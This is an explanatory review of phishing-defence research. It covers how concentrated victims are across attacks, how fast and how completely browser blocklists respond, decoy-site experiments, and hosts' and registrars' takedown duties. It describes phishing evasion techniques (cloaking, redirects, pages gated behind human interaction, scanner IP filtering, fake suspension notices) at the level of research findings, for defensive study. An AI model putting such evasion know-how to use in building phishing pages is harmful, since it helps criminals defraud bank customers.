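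Oest and colleagues treat the 7.42% fraud rate among phishing-page visitors as a minimum, because they could not track visitors who had no cookie. However, they give no fraud rate for customers who never opened a phishing page, and some of the 7.42% may have had their passwords stolen in another way.

### A few attacks draw most of the victims

To compare attacks by size, Oest and colleagues grouped the phishing addresses by domain and ranked the groups by requests from identified customers. The largest 5% of attacks accounted for 77.79% of these requests, and the largest 10% for 89.13%.

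Because victims are spread so unevenly, a defence can catch most phishing attacks and still prevent little harm. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks with this distribution. A blocklist that stops the 900 smallest before anyone visits them covers 90% of attacks but prevents only 11% of visits. Stopping only the 50 largest would prevent 78% of visits, even though coverage would be just 5%. Counts of the phishing pages an AI developer has refused to write have the same problem, since ten thousand refusals may protect fewer people than one successful page harms.

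The largest attacks varied widely in how long they lasted. The biggest ran for 259 days on a hacked website and drew about 560 customer requests a day. The tenth biggest, on a free hosting service, drew 49,627 in a single day. Of the top 20, nine were over within a week and nine lasted three weeks or more. The nine long attacks accounted for 56% of the top 20's customer requests, and removing those sites in their second week would have prevented many visits. The nine short ones accounted for 38%, and only a very fast defence could have done much against them.

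Long attacks survived partly because the criminals kept changing addresses. The average time from first to last victim was 21 hours for a single attack, but 13.55 days when Oest and colleagues counted everything on one domain as one attack. The researchers reported several of the large attacks to blocklists and hosting companies. By the time a blocklist had added the reported address, the criminals had moved the page to another folder or subdomain, and the researchers had to report it again.

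Eight of the top 20 gave each visitor a web address that worked only for them, so a scanner following up a victim's report would find nothing. Some sites showed unwanted visitors a false notice that the host had suspended the page. Others asked visitors to prove they were human, which kept automated scanners out and probably made the page look more trustworthy. Two passed everything the victim typed to the real site and displayed its replies, which defeats most kinds of login that require a second code.

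It isn't clear that these tricks made the attacks large. Oest and colleagues closely inspected the most successful pages but not a comparable set of unsuccessful ones, and cloaking is the norm in phishing. They did measure one feature across attacks of all sizes, the encrypted connection that browsers used to mark with a padlock. Encrypted pages made up 67% of the addresses but attracted 86% of the customers whose accounts were later misused.

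All of these results come from one financial brand. They cover only 39.1% of the phishing hostnames (roughly, sites) known to have targeted it, because the company cannot see a page that loads nothing from its servers and never sends victims back to its site. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that research limited to domains known to PayPal may be biased towards certain types of attack. The method also leaves out sites that never appeared on either list, so the true share of victims who visited a site while it was unlisted is probably higher than 62%.

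### How many fresh pages browsers block

Oest and colleagues could see victims arrive, but not which of them had seen a warning. Other researchers open new phishing pages in several browsers and record which browsers show a warning. This measures coverage directly but gives no information about victims.

*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng et al., 2009) tested eight anti-phishing toolbars on 191 phishing pages less than half an hour old. Most of the toolbars caught under 20% of the pages at first. Twelve hours later, the blocklists contained between 47% and 83% of the pages, depending on the list. But 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours, so many pages were added after their campaign had ended. Two tools that also used page features to detect phishing did significantly better at the start.

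Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent test in *ReDence*. They built an AI system that investigates suspicious websites by clicking through them, filling in forms and checking their claims elsewhere on the web. From 1 to 28 October 2026 they ran it on sites that had just received a security certificate, much as Bijmans and colleagues had done for Dutch banks. The system examined 552,809 working websites and flagged 4,054. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 4,042 were scams. Of the confirmed scams, 934 tried to steal login details, and the others included fake shops, investment frauds and sham job offers.

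As soon as the system flagged a site, the researchers opened it in Chrome with Enhanced Protection on, in Edge, and with browser extensions from Malwarebytes and Norton. Chrome warned on 44.1% of the sites that stole login details, Edge on 41.6%, and at least one of the four tools on 61.2%. Chrome warned on 7.9% of the other 3,108 scams. Blocklists therefore do fairly well against copied login pages but offer little protection against fake shops, which an AI site builder can produce just as easily.

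Kaur and colleagues reported every site to all four services and revisited the sites for seven days. Chrome's coverage of all 4,042 scams rose from 16.3% to 33.0%. For the 374 sites that imitated banks and card companies, it rose from 44.1% to 69.8%. When Chrome did not warn about one of these 374 sites immediately but did later, the median delay was about 30 hours. If attacks still last as long as they did in 2019, with 21 hours between the first and last victim, many of those warnings came after the last victim. Some may have been in time, because a search of certificates can find a site well before the criminal sends any messages.

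The seven-day figures also depend on the researchers' help. Google confirmed that their reports helped it identify 83 of the sites, and it might have found the others on its own or not at all. Chrome's initial 44.1% does not depend on those reports, but it covers only sites that the system found. Phishing pages on hacked websites or free hosting services often use existing certificates, which the search would not have picked up. The researchers also checked 2,000 of the sites the system had passed as harmless and found one scam. That rate would mean the system missed roughly 270 in total, although a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

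Adding more blocklists helps but doesn't close the gap. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and looks for others in the same campaign. It found 77,391 new addresses. At least one of 90 security products later flagged 80.5% of them. None flagged the rest, though some of those may have been harmless. The researchers compared the results with a list of popular websites and found no errors, but this check would not catch an obscure, harmless site mistaken for phishing.

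Commercial laboratories test browsers more often, on smaller samples. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) reports four rounds of 250 phishing pages each. *Microsoft Edge* (2026), a technology blog post, reports the next round, in January 2026.

| Share of phishing pages blocked | January 2025 | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
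| Chrome | 70% | 63% | 50% | 41% | 72% |
| Edge | 73% | 71% | 68% | 65% | 70% |
| Firefox | 70% | 72% | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| Opera | 45% | 53% | 72% | 74% | 74% |

Chance would move a result from 250 pages by about six percentage points either way, so Chrome's fall during 2025 was real for the pages tested. Its recovery within two months suggests a temporary fault or a change in the kind of page tested. At least three security vendors supported the 2025 tests, which may matter because antivirus products from companies such as Avast and Norton scored 95%, far above the browsers.

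The gap between Chrome and Firefox in November is odd, because both rely on Google Safe Browsing. If Google had failed to list the pages, Firefox should have missed them too. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found a larger gap in an earlier test on Windows, where Firefox blocked 85% of phishing sites and Chrome 28%. According to ITPro's *Google Chrome branded the least effective browser for stopping phishing attacks*, that test used 800 newly created sites. AV-Comparatives does not explain the difference, and until someone does, Chrome's score in such a test is an uncertain guide to what Google's blocklist contains.

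Norn Labs, a start-up that offers a rival Chrome extension, reported a much lower figure for Google in March 2026. It found that Safe Browsing had missed 84% of 254 phishing sites in February, which means it flagged about 41. In *Google Safe Browsing missed 84% of confirmed phishing sites*, jdup7 (2026), who represented the company on the forum Hacker News, said that the sites came from public threat feeds and that a person had confirmed each one. Google does not appear to have replied publicly.

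The margin of error for a random sample of 254 sites would be under five percentage points, so the sample's size, which several readers thought too small, matters less than which sites the feeds happened to contain. If many were on large hosting services, where a blocklist has to list each page separately, this could explain part of the gap between Norn Labs' 16% and the 44.1% that Kaur and colleagues measured.

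Readers had a stronger objection to the comparison with Norn Labs' own extension. Its automatic scan caught 238 of the 254 phishing sites but also flagged six of the nine legitimate sites in the data, and its more thorough scan flagged all nine. jdup7 answered that people had submitted those nine as suspicious, so they were unusually hard to clear. Even so, nine sites are too few to show whether the extension's error rate would be tolerable in a browser with billions of users. None of the browsers in AV-Comparatives' 2025 tests blocked a legitimate page.

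In the same discussion, jdup7 guessed that Safe Browsing catches almost none of these sites when they launch and more as time passes. Sheng and colleagues found the same pattern in 2009. It may explain much of the disagreement between recent tests, since a laboratory that tries a page a few hours later will see more warnings.

None of these tests recorded how many people each page deceived. If victims are still as concentrated as Oest and colleagues found, a browser that blocks 44% of phishing attacks from the start could prevent more than 90% of visits or as few as 5%, depending on which attacks it blocks.

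## Tests of blocklists with decoy phishing sites

When a browser shows no warning on a real phishing page, an outsider can't tell whether the blocklist's operator never discovered the page or misjudged it. Researchers can tell which happened by building a decoy page and reporting it themselves. They know when the page went online, who received the report and at what minute, so if the browser still shows no warning a day later, they know it isn't because nobody told the operator.

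### How a decoy test works

The largest of these tests is *PhishTime*, in which Oest and colleagues ran 2,862 decoys between May 2019 and January 2020. They followed the same procedure in each of six rounds:

1. They registered a new .com domain for each decoy, except where they were testing the reuse of old ones. They did this six months ahead and built the names from random English words, so that neither the name nor its age would look suspicious.
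2. They put a copy of PayPal's login page on each domain, with PayPal's permission. The page discarded anything a visitor typed.
3. They divided the decoys into batches of 54. Within an experiment, batches differed in only one feature, such as whether the link led straight to the page or through a redirect.
4. They reported the decoys at about the same time of day in every round, in most experiments to Google and several other organisations at once.
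5. For a week, 40 virtual machines checked each decoy at least every ten minutes in six desktop browsers. The decoys showed these machines a harmless page, so that the checks themselves would not attract attention.

Real phishing pages differ in many ways, so the victim data could not show, for instance, whether the largest attacks were large because of cloaking. If two batches of decoys differ only in a redirect, the redirect probably causes any large difference in how fast blocklists react.

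Decoys are less realistic in other respects. Nobody sends thousands of emails linking to a decoy, so blocklists don't get the signals that a spam campaign would give them. But the researchers report each decoy as soon as it goes live, which hardly ever happens to a real phishing page. Decoys therefore measure how well a blocklist handles a report, but are a poor measure of how well it finds pages by itself.

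### PhishFarm and the missing warnings on phones

For *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues set up 2,380 decoy phishing sites and reported subsets of them to ten anti-phishing organisations. In the main round, in July 2018, they divided 1,980 decoys into five groups of 396 and reported each group to only one organisation. A sixth of the decoys admitted every visitor. The rest each used one of five filters copied from real phishing kits, such as one that admitted only phones and another that admitted only computers in the United States. *Wild Wild Phish*, a set of slides by Doupé, one of the researchers, gives the overall results.

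| Decoys | A scanner reached the page | At least one browser warned | Average time to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to every visitor | 97.4% | 49.4% | 126 minutes |
| Cloaked | 61.4% | 23.0% | 238 minutes |

Cloaking more than halved the chance of a warning and nearly doubled the delay. Even without cloaking, half of the decoys never produced a warning in any browser, although scanners reached almost all of them. Some of the organisations that received the reports don't run a browser blocklist, so many reports probably went no further than the first recipient. Oest and colleagues later criticised their own design, because reporting to a single organisation mixes up discovery with detection and makes blocklists look slower than they are.

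The researchers also found that Chrome, Safari and Firefox on phones showed no phishing warnings between mid-2017 and late 2018. Sophos quotes them calling this a "gaping hole", since the browsers had settings that implied protection. Cyware traces the fault to Google Safe Browsing, which all three browsers used, and reports that Mozilla fixed Firefox in mid-September 2018 and Google followed within days. A failure like this can last a long time because users who see no warnings can't tell whether the protection is broken or they have never opened a listed page.

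### Plain pages and evasive ones

Before building the decoys for *PhishTime*, Oest and colleagues studied real phishing attacks. They watched 4,393 phishing addresses that targeted PayPal and reported any that browsers did not already block. Only 183 were still unlisted two hours later. Of these, 96 never appeared on any browser's blocklist before they went offline, after an average of 17 hours. Almost all of the 183 reached victims through a redirect, and at least 146 turned away visitors who looked like scanners. The researchers copied these features in their decoys.

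They found that blocklists were quick to list plain decoys with no evasion. Opera's took 55 minutes on average and Google's 56, counting from the report and leaving out decoys that were never listed. Opera's list caught only 60.5% of the plain decoys, however, so Google's result is the more impressive one. Microsoft's SmartScreen caught slightly more than Google but took nearly three hours. (The paper's text gives 3 hours 47 minutes for SmartScreen, but the six rounds average out at about an hour less, in line with its table of results.)

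| Decoys | Google: share listed | Google: typical delay | Microsoft: share listed | Microsoft: typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9% | 56 min | 93.2% | 2 h 48 min |
| Behind a shortened bit.ly link | 86.1% | 2 h 58 min | 88.0% | 12 h 45 min |
| Behind a redirect on another .com domain | 88.9% | 2 h 48 min | 87.0% | 9 h 35 min |
| Behind a redirect that also turned away known scanners | 84.3% | 2 h 43 min | 86.6% | 10 h 1 min |

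The redirected decoys also used simple cloaking, but cloaking alone made almost no difference to Google's list, so the redirect seems to have caused most of the delay. Oest and colleagues report that common evasion techniques caused an average delay of up to 2 hours 58 minutes and made detection up to 19% less likely. That delay applies to Google's list. Warnings for the same pages took much longer to appear in Microsoft's browsers.

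The researchers also put new decoys on domains that had hosted earlier ones, and browsers blocked only 4.3% of the new addresses from the start. Criminals who reuse a domain can therefore expect a new page to go some time without warnings, even if a blocklist caught their last page there.

In the third round, Google's coverage of plain decoys fell to 64.8%, compared with 98% or higher in each of the other five rounds. The researchers checked that their reports had arrived, repeated the test and got the same result. The most likely cause was a fault at PayPal, whose scanner had stopped visiting most of the decoys reported to it. PayPal later fixed the fault. Google had received all of these reports directly, so blocklists evidently depend on each other's data more than an outsider would guess. Oest and colleagues warn that criminals could exploit such a failure by launching many attacks while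 it lasts.

Even with these delays, blocklists were much faster than takedowns. Over the same months, one major takedown company took a median of 23.6 hours to remove real phishing pages that targeted PayPal. Oest and colleagues suggest that blocklists could make takedowns unnecessary where blocklist coverage is good enough, but coverage fell far short of that for some kinds of page.

### Pages that wait for a human

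Among the 96 real sites that no blocklist had caught, Oest and colleagues found eight that showed the phishing page only after an action such as solving a puzzle, clicking a button or moving the mouse. A scanner that only loads the site doesn't reach the phishing page. The researchers built 324 decoys of this kind, in six batches. Google and Opera listed none. Microsoft listed 43% of one batch, but only because its software misclassified the puzzle's scrambled code as malware.

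Another batch of decoys in the same experiment turned away known scanners but required no action from the visitor. Google listed all 54, typically within 1 hour 37 minutes, so requiring a human action must have defeated the scanners. Doupé reports a similar result from a separate test of 150 decoys that required interaction. Chrome and Opera blocked none of them, and Edge blocked 21.

Google asked the researchers for details after *PhishTime*, and scanners may well handle such pages better now. Real pages of this kind were rare in 2019, at eight of 4,393 addresses, but APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* warns that a trick that works for a few gangs can quickly spread to the rest. It adds that APWG's engineers and members see that a significant share of the addresses reported by experts never reach browser blocklists, so blocklists miss real phishing sites as well as decoys.

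### How common evasion is

According to Doupé, the share of phishing sites that hid their content with scripts in the visitor's browser rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. Many more sites filter visitors on the server. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026), Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues examined the code of 1,300 phishing kits collected between 2020 and 2023 and found that only 284 (22%) had no means of evasion.

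The most common method, used by 600 kits, was to block visitors by network address. These kits blocked search engines, security companies and universities that study phishing. Google's addresses appeared in 412 kits and Microsoft's in 347. Another 140 kits sent the visitor to a new copy of the page at a random web address to evade blocklists.

Most of this evasion is not very sophisticated. Ousat and colleagues found that 126 kits contained identical files for filtering visitors, and that the methods had hardly changed over the years. They argue that so much copying makes kits easier to recognise. The decoy tests are also fairly encouraging, since Google eventually listed most pages that used the common filters. A filter usually gives a kit's user a few hours without warnings and rarely permanent safety, but a few hours are still useful to a criminal whose attack lasts less than a day. Ousat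 and colleagues also caution that the kits they could not collect may be more sophisticated.

Two reports from 2026 show criminals using cloaking against the people who investigate complaints as well as against scanners. Help Net Security's *Fake bank websites play dead to evade security scanners* describes cloaked copies of bank sites that criminals push to the top of search results. The security company Fortra tracked them for three months and counted 40% more cases in the second quarter of 2026. Victims find the sites through search engines, so a suspicious customer may have no phishing email to forward to the bank.

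*Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake ‘Suspended’ Pages to Evade Takedowns* (Arghire, 2026) describes more than 200 sites that showed the phishing page to first-time visitors and a false account suspension notice to returning visitors. A bank employee who opens the page, writes a complaint and then checks the link again may conclude that the host has already acted. Hosts that verify complaints by opening the link can make the same mistake. Some of the largest attacks of 2018 and 2019 also used false suspension notices.

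### Reports that carry evidence

Oest and colleagues tested whether sending evidence with a report helps get cloaked phishing pages blocklisted. They built 108 decoys that admitted only visitors from the United States, a filter that had worked every time against Google in 2018. They reported half through Google's ordinary form and half through its Suspicious Site Reporter, which also sends a screenshot and the page's code.

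| Route | Earliest listing | Median delay of listed decoys | Listed within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 20 minutes | 38 minutes | 11 of 54 (20.4%) |
| Address with evidence | 50 minutes | 10 h 13 min | 49 of 54 (90.7%) |

Reports with evidence had a longer median delay, but the two medians describe very different groups of decoys. The ordinary form's median covers only the 11 decoys that were easiest for Google to catch, and the form led to no more listings after about four hours. By the fifth hour the reports with evidence had caught up, and Google went on to list another 38 decoys that it would probably have missed otherwise. Half of the decoys reported through the ordinary form had shown a scanner the phishing page at some point, so even a successful visit often didn't lead to a listing.

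Submitting evidence with reports made Google's list far more complete, but listing was still slow. A typical attack ends about 21 hours after its first victim, so many of these listings would have come late. Oest and colleagues ran the comparison only once, and the extension accepted only manual reports, so a bank could not have used it to report thousands of addresses. They recommend opening such channels to trusted automated systems, which could then report exactly how they got past a page's cloaking.

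### What Chrome's own classifier added

Chrome also has a classifier, a small machine-learning model on the user's device, that scores pages as the user opens them, without waiting for a report. It should be much harder to fool by cloaking, because it scores the same page the victim sees. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) followed this classifier through three years of Chrome versions.

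The classifier scores a page using features such as its words, structure and address. If the score is high enough, Chrome warns the user and sends the address and features to Google, which can then add the page to the blocklist for other users. With a good classifier, Chrome could therefore report a phishing page the first time a potential victim visits it.

In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues opened 300 real phishing pages from PhishTank in Chrome. The browser failed to score a third of them, in some cases because it could not extract the pages' features within its half-second limit. It flagged 14% of the pages it did score, or about 9% of the total. For another sample of 100 pages that month, the researchers report a detection rate of 4%.

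The researchers then used decoys to test whether the classifier helped other users by adding sites to the blocklist. Google blocklisted one of the 175 decoys that nobody reported and 310 of the 315 that the researchers reported. Reports led to nearly all of the listings, whatever the classifier or Chrome's early version of real-time checking contributed. Smaller tests in 2021 gave the same result, and Google acknowledged the problem.

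By April 2023, Google had added a second model that compares a page's appearance with known phishing targets. Pourmohamad and colleagues tested the new version on 245 unreported decoys.

| Unreported decoys, April 2023 | Listed within seven days |
|---|---|
| Login page, no cloaking | 57 of 105 |
| Login page with cloaking | 4 of 70 |
| Page that does not open with a login form, no cloaking | 0 of 70 |

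More than half of the plain login pages reached the blocklist without anyone reporting them, a big improvement on 2020. But none were listed in the first half hour, and only about 10% were listed in the first hour. The pages without a login form asked the visitor to scan a code or take some other step first, and Chrome's models seem to have relied on the form to recognise phishing.

The result for cloaked pages is odd, because cloaking does not hide a page from a classifier on the victim's device. Google's servers probably visit a flagged page before blocking it for everyone, and the cloaked page shows them harmless content. Pourmohamad and colleagues suspect that this visit happens but could not observe it. If they are right, a better model on the device might protect its own user from a cloaked page but do little to protect other people.

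Coverage on phones had improved more clearly. In *PhishTime*, Chrome and Safari on phones warned about 57.8% of plain decoys and none of the decoys that only phones could open. In April 2023, Chrome's coverage on phones matched its coverage on computers.

The 2023 figures may understate how well Chrome detects phishing now, because Google made real-time checks the default and added its Gemini scam check after the last of these decoy tests.

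### Why 55 minutes and nine hours are both right

The 55-minute delay is much shorter than the almost nine hours in the victim data from the same period, but the two studies measured different intervals. The decoy tests measured the time from a report to the blocklists until a browser showed a warning. The victim data covers the time from the first victim's arrival until the phishing address entered the APWG's list or the targeted company's own.

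The Larkfield example combines the two delays. The table adds Google's delays from *PhishTime* to the average delay from the victim data, on the assumption that Google receives a report when the address enters the list.

| Larkfield page | Plain | Behind a shortened link |
|---|---|---|
| First victim | 09:06 | 09:06 |
| Address enters the list and Google gets a report | 17:50 | 17:50 |
| Google's warning appears | 18:46 | 20:48 |
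| Delay counted from the report | 56 min | 2 h 58 min |
| Delay counted from the first victim | 9 h 40 min | 11 h 42 min |

The time before the report accounts for 90% of the total delay for the plain page and 75% for the evasive one. If Google halved its response time for plain pages, customers would be warned after 9 hours and 12 minutes, which is 28 minutes sooner. Finding the page an hour after the first victim would get them the warning almost eight hours sooner.

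The assumption about Google is generous, because an address on the APWG's list still has to reach Google. When Oest and colleagues reported decoys only to the APWG, Google took 2 hours 47 minutes to list them, nearly two hours longer than when they also reported them to Google directly. But the two studies agree reasonably well where they overlap. In the victim data, the share of victims whose browser could warn them had fallen by more than half within two hours of listing, roughly when one would expect from the decoy results.

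Blocklists may take longer than one to three hours to respond to phishing pages in 2026. Kaur and colleagues found a median delay of about 30 hours for fake bank sites this October, though that figure excludes sites that Chrome blocked at once and so covers the harder cases. The 2019 decoy tests also benefited from a reporting channel that Google had not yet opened to the public.

Security services are also still slow to discover phishing sites. *One Phishing Kit, 29 Fake Banks* (Talampas, 2026) describes 29 fake banking sites built from a single kit on disposable domains. When the sites first appeared, security services that rate websites had little or no information on most of them.

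APWG's proposed monitoring programme would measure how quickly blocklists respond to real phishing pages rather than decoys. It would count the time from when a page is reported, or from when it was discovered if the reporter gives that time, so it would still leave out the hours when victims visit the page before anyone has noticed it.

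## Why hosts and registrars act, delay or remove the wrong site

A host or registrar that receives a takedown request has to decide whether to cut off one of its customers, often based on a report from someone it doesn't know. The company earns nothing by agreeing, and a mistake can take an innocent business offline. Timing data show that some companies act within hours and others take weeks. Interviews, contracts and company records help explain the difference.

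### What makes a request succeed

For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people from 18 organisations. Of the 22 interviews, six were with British police, five with takedown companies and six with organisations that criminals imitate. The researchers kept the roles of the remaining interviewees vague to protect their identities, but some worked for hosts. The interviewees estimated that they had removed about 1.3 million websites in total.

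Courts can order a removal, but most takedowns are voluntary. Someone sends the host a notice, and the host can act on it because crime breaches its terms of service. Takedown companies told researchers that they get faster service by adapting each notice to its recipient. One host wants them to open a ticket in its own system, another prefers an encrypted list of addresses, and a third expects a phone call in Mandarin. The companies also build relationships with the staff who handle complaints at large hosts and registrars.

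The police usually sent their own standard form, but one officer said that registrars responded to about 80% of police requests by asking for a court order. An order takes time and money, and it has to come from a court in the right country. Getting foreign police to preserve evidence and seize a server can take three months, so British police did this only in serious cases. When a phishing page lasts only a day or two, asking for a court order has the same effect as refusing the request.

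Two interviewees said that some police forces had threatened companies with prosecution or the loss of their accreditation, and Hutchings and colleagues think such threats taught companies to insist on a court order. Police also ask companies to remove sites that are less obviously illegal than a fake bank. In 2013 the registrar easyDNS refused a request from a London police unit for intellectual property crime because no court had ruled on the website, but its policy was to act on phishing without a court order. The 80% figure covers all kinds of sites, so it probably overstates the resistance police meet over phishing pages.

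The police interviewees had averaged 119 takedowns per year of experience, while those from takedown companies had averaged 21,596. Hutchings and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers, because some organisations count requests rather than removals, or count every address separately. But counting rules are unlikely to explain a 180-fold gap. The researchers conclude the police should concentrate the work in a specialist unit or pay a company to do it. Britain's Home Office funded most of the study, and this conclusion was unfavourable to the police, whom it oversees. However, the takedown companies were describing their own success, and nobody had sent the same requests through both the police and the companies to compare the results. Hutchings and colleagues say a randomised trial would be the proper test.

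### Rival companies with separate lists

A phishing page can stay up because the company responsible for requesting its removal doesn't know about it. Banks often hire a takedown company to remove pages that imitate them, and in 2008 these companies sold their lists of phishing sites but did not share them with each other. Company A could therefore know about a page imitating a bank that had hired company B, while B did nothing because it was unaware of the page.

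Moore and Clayton's *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (2008) measured the effect of takedown companies not sharing their lists of phishing sites. It used six months of lists from several sources, including two rival companies. Sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late, according to Clayton's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that the responsible company did not know about more than a third of the pages imitating its client banks.

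*Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (Clayton, 2008), a set of slides, breaks down the lifetimes of phishing sites imitating one brand. On free hosting services, the sites lasted an average of 4.3 hours if the brand's owner knew about them and 114.7 hours if it did not. On hacked machines, the averages were 3.5 and 103.8 hours. The unknown sites may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of one that would explain gaps this large. The two-day figure for late discovery is less certain, because a company can discover a site late only if the site is still online, so that group contains more long-lived sites.

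Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. That total is very uncertain because it relies on their earlier rough figures for victims per site and losses per victim. The split between the two companies' clients is more useful because it suggests why sharing was so hard to arrange.

| Money at risk over six months | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
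|---|---|---|
| Without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| With sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Reduction | $163 million | $3.5 million |

Sharing data would have helped Company A's clients a great deal and Company B's very little. B may have been better at finding sites, or may have had smaller clients. Either way, if B had shared its data for free, it would have helped a competitor and gained almost nothing in return.

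Eric Olson, a vice president of the takedown company Cyveillance, argued in a comment on Clayton's post that finding phishing sites quickly takes a lot of investment, and that companies forced to share the results with weaker rivals would put their money into other products. Banks would then have only the weakest companies to choose from. Moore and Clayton replied that antivirus companies had shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s without this happening, but Olson did not accept the comparison.

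Moore responded with a proposal in *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing*, on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Companies would send every phishing address they found to a trusted organisation such as the APWG, which would record who submitted it and when, and pass it to all members at once. Each company would still check and remove the sites that imitated its own clients. An auditor would regularly work out who had helped whom, and companies that had received more help than they gave would pay a finder's fee.

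Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each look for phishing sites that imitate their clients. Of 500 sites imitating A's client, A finds 400 and B finds the other 100. Of 500 imitating B's client, B finds 300 and A finds the other 200. If they share what they find, A gives B 200 addresses and receives 100, so B pays A for the extra 100. A company that invests in finding sites would then earn money from those its rivals missed.

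A fee also gives companies a reason to cheat. A member could copy an address from the shared list and claim to have found it independently. Moore suggested planting a few fake addresses in the list to expose anyone who claimed to have found them. One reader pointed out that a dishonest company could create phishing sites aimed at a rival's client and collect the fee for finding them. Moore thought a clever auditor might catch this, but conceded that the club would need some basic trust among its members.

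Existing contracts were another obstacle. Responding to Moore's proposal, an employee of PhishLabs, another takedown company, said that takedown companies often found sites in spam data from internet providers, and that many of those providers did not allow them to pass the addresses on.

In October 2009, rival security companies and the organisations under attack met in Seattle because a phishing gang known as Avalanche had become a big enough problem to make them cooperate. According to Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing*, they began to share data they had kept to themselves, and several of them would press a registrar about the same domain at once. The article reports that fake sites then came down much faster. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher, called it the most coordinated effort he had seen in five years of anti-phishing work.

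The APWG's eCrime eXchange is the closest thing today to the club Moore proposed. According to iQ Global, its managers may question a member that repeatedly submits harmless addresses, ask what systems produced the reports and review the data-sharing agreement. Other organisations share data in pairs. For example, PhishFort, which looks for fake cryptocurrency sites, has people review what its software flags and passes the results to Spamhaus.

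These arrangements leave large gaps. In Kaur and colleagues' test in October 2026, about one in six login-stealing sites set off a warning in another security tool but not in Chrome. AI developers that each see part of the same campaign would face much the same choice about whether to share what they see.

### What the rules require

Hosts and registrars also have formal duties. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, has contracts with the registries for generic endings such as .com and with the registrars that sell names under them. The contracts do not cover country endings such as .nl. From 2013, they required registrars to review the authorities' well-founded reports of illegal activity within 24 hours and respond appropriately. Since 5 April 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or some other kinds of abuse must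 also act "promptly" to stop or disrupt it, whoever sent the report. A registry must either act itself or send the evidence to the registrar.

ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains that evidence is actionable if it lets the registrar make a reasonable judgement. A good report might include the page's full address and a screenshot showing which bank it imitates. If the report is missing something, the registrar must still investigate and should check what it can easily see, such as activity on the customer's account.

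ICANN sets registrars no fixed deadline for acting, but gives two examples of acceptable behaviour. In one, a new customer's five-day-old domain contains only a copy of a bank's login page, and the registrar suspends the domain within two business days. In the other, the phishing page is on one branch's section of a car dealer's three-year-old domain, which the whole company uses for email. Suspending the domain would cut off every branch, so within three business days the registrar tells the owner to remove the page by a set date.

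The average attack in Oest and colleagues' victim data ended within a day, so a registrar could follow the bank example exactly and still suspend the domain after the last victim had visited. ICANN says some cases call for faster action, but it judges promptness case by case.

Since February 2024, Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act has required every host serving EU customers to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The sender should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact address and usually identify themselves, and must state that the report is made in good faith. The host must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay and tell the sender the outcome.

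The Act sets no deadline in hours either. A host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but a report that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge. The host can then lose its protection if it doesn't act quickly. A copied bank login page on a week-old domain is among the most obvious cases, provided the host can see the page. Article 16 does not apply to a registrar that only sells the domain name, because it does not store the page.

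### Whether the new duties made removal faster

Studies of ICANN's 2024 rules seem to conflict. SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* (2025) reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024. DNSRF's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up* (2025) found that in March 2025 registrars and registries acted on about 21% of reported domains within 24 hours, up from 11% the previous September, and on 48% within seven days, up from 18%. The average delay was eight days.

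The figures can all be right, because the 94% appears to include actions that took weeks. DNSRF, a research group, also counted only actions that stopped the whole domain from working, so it would have recorded no action if a registrar had followed ICANN's car dealer example and got the owner to delete the page. Its first figures date from five months after the rules took effect, so they include no baseline from before the rules. DNSRF says it is too early to credit the rules with the improvement. It also treats 24 hours as the standard in the contract, although ICANN sets no 24-hour limit for stopping abuse.

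ICANN's enforcement is small compared with the problem. In the first six months of enforcing its DNS abuse requirements, it opened 192 investigations and issued two formal notices of breach, according to ICANN's *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025). NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations over two years, which led to action against more than 25,000 domains. By comparison, Rose and Aaron's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026) found that 8.5 million of the generic domains registered in 2025 were on blocklists by May 2026 for phishing, malware, scams and other abuse.

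The rules may still have had a wider effect. A registrar that suspends a domain as soon as someone reports it gives ICANN nothing to investigate. According to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN, ICANN's Board told governments that enforcement figures alone could not measure the rules' overall effect, because ICANN sees only the cases that reach it.

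Rose and Aaron's case studies suggest that many registrars and registries are still doing little. Only 7% of the blocklisted .loan domains, 9% of those under .gift and 16% of those under .pink had been removed. Rose and Aaron then looked for unlisted domains that seemed to belong to the same buyers because they shared registrars, servers and a naming pattern and had been registered within minutes of each other. They found about 40,900 under the three endings, and none had been suspended.

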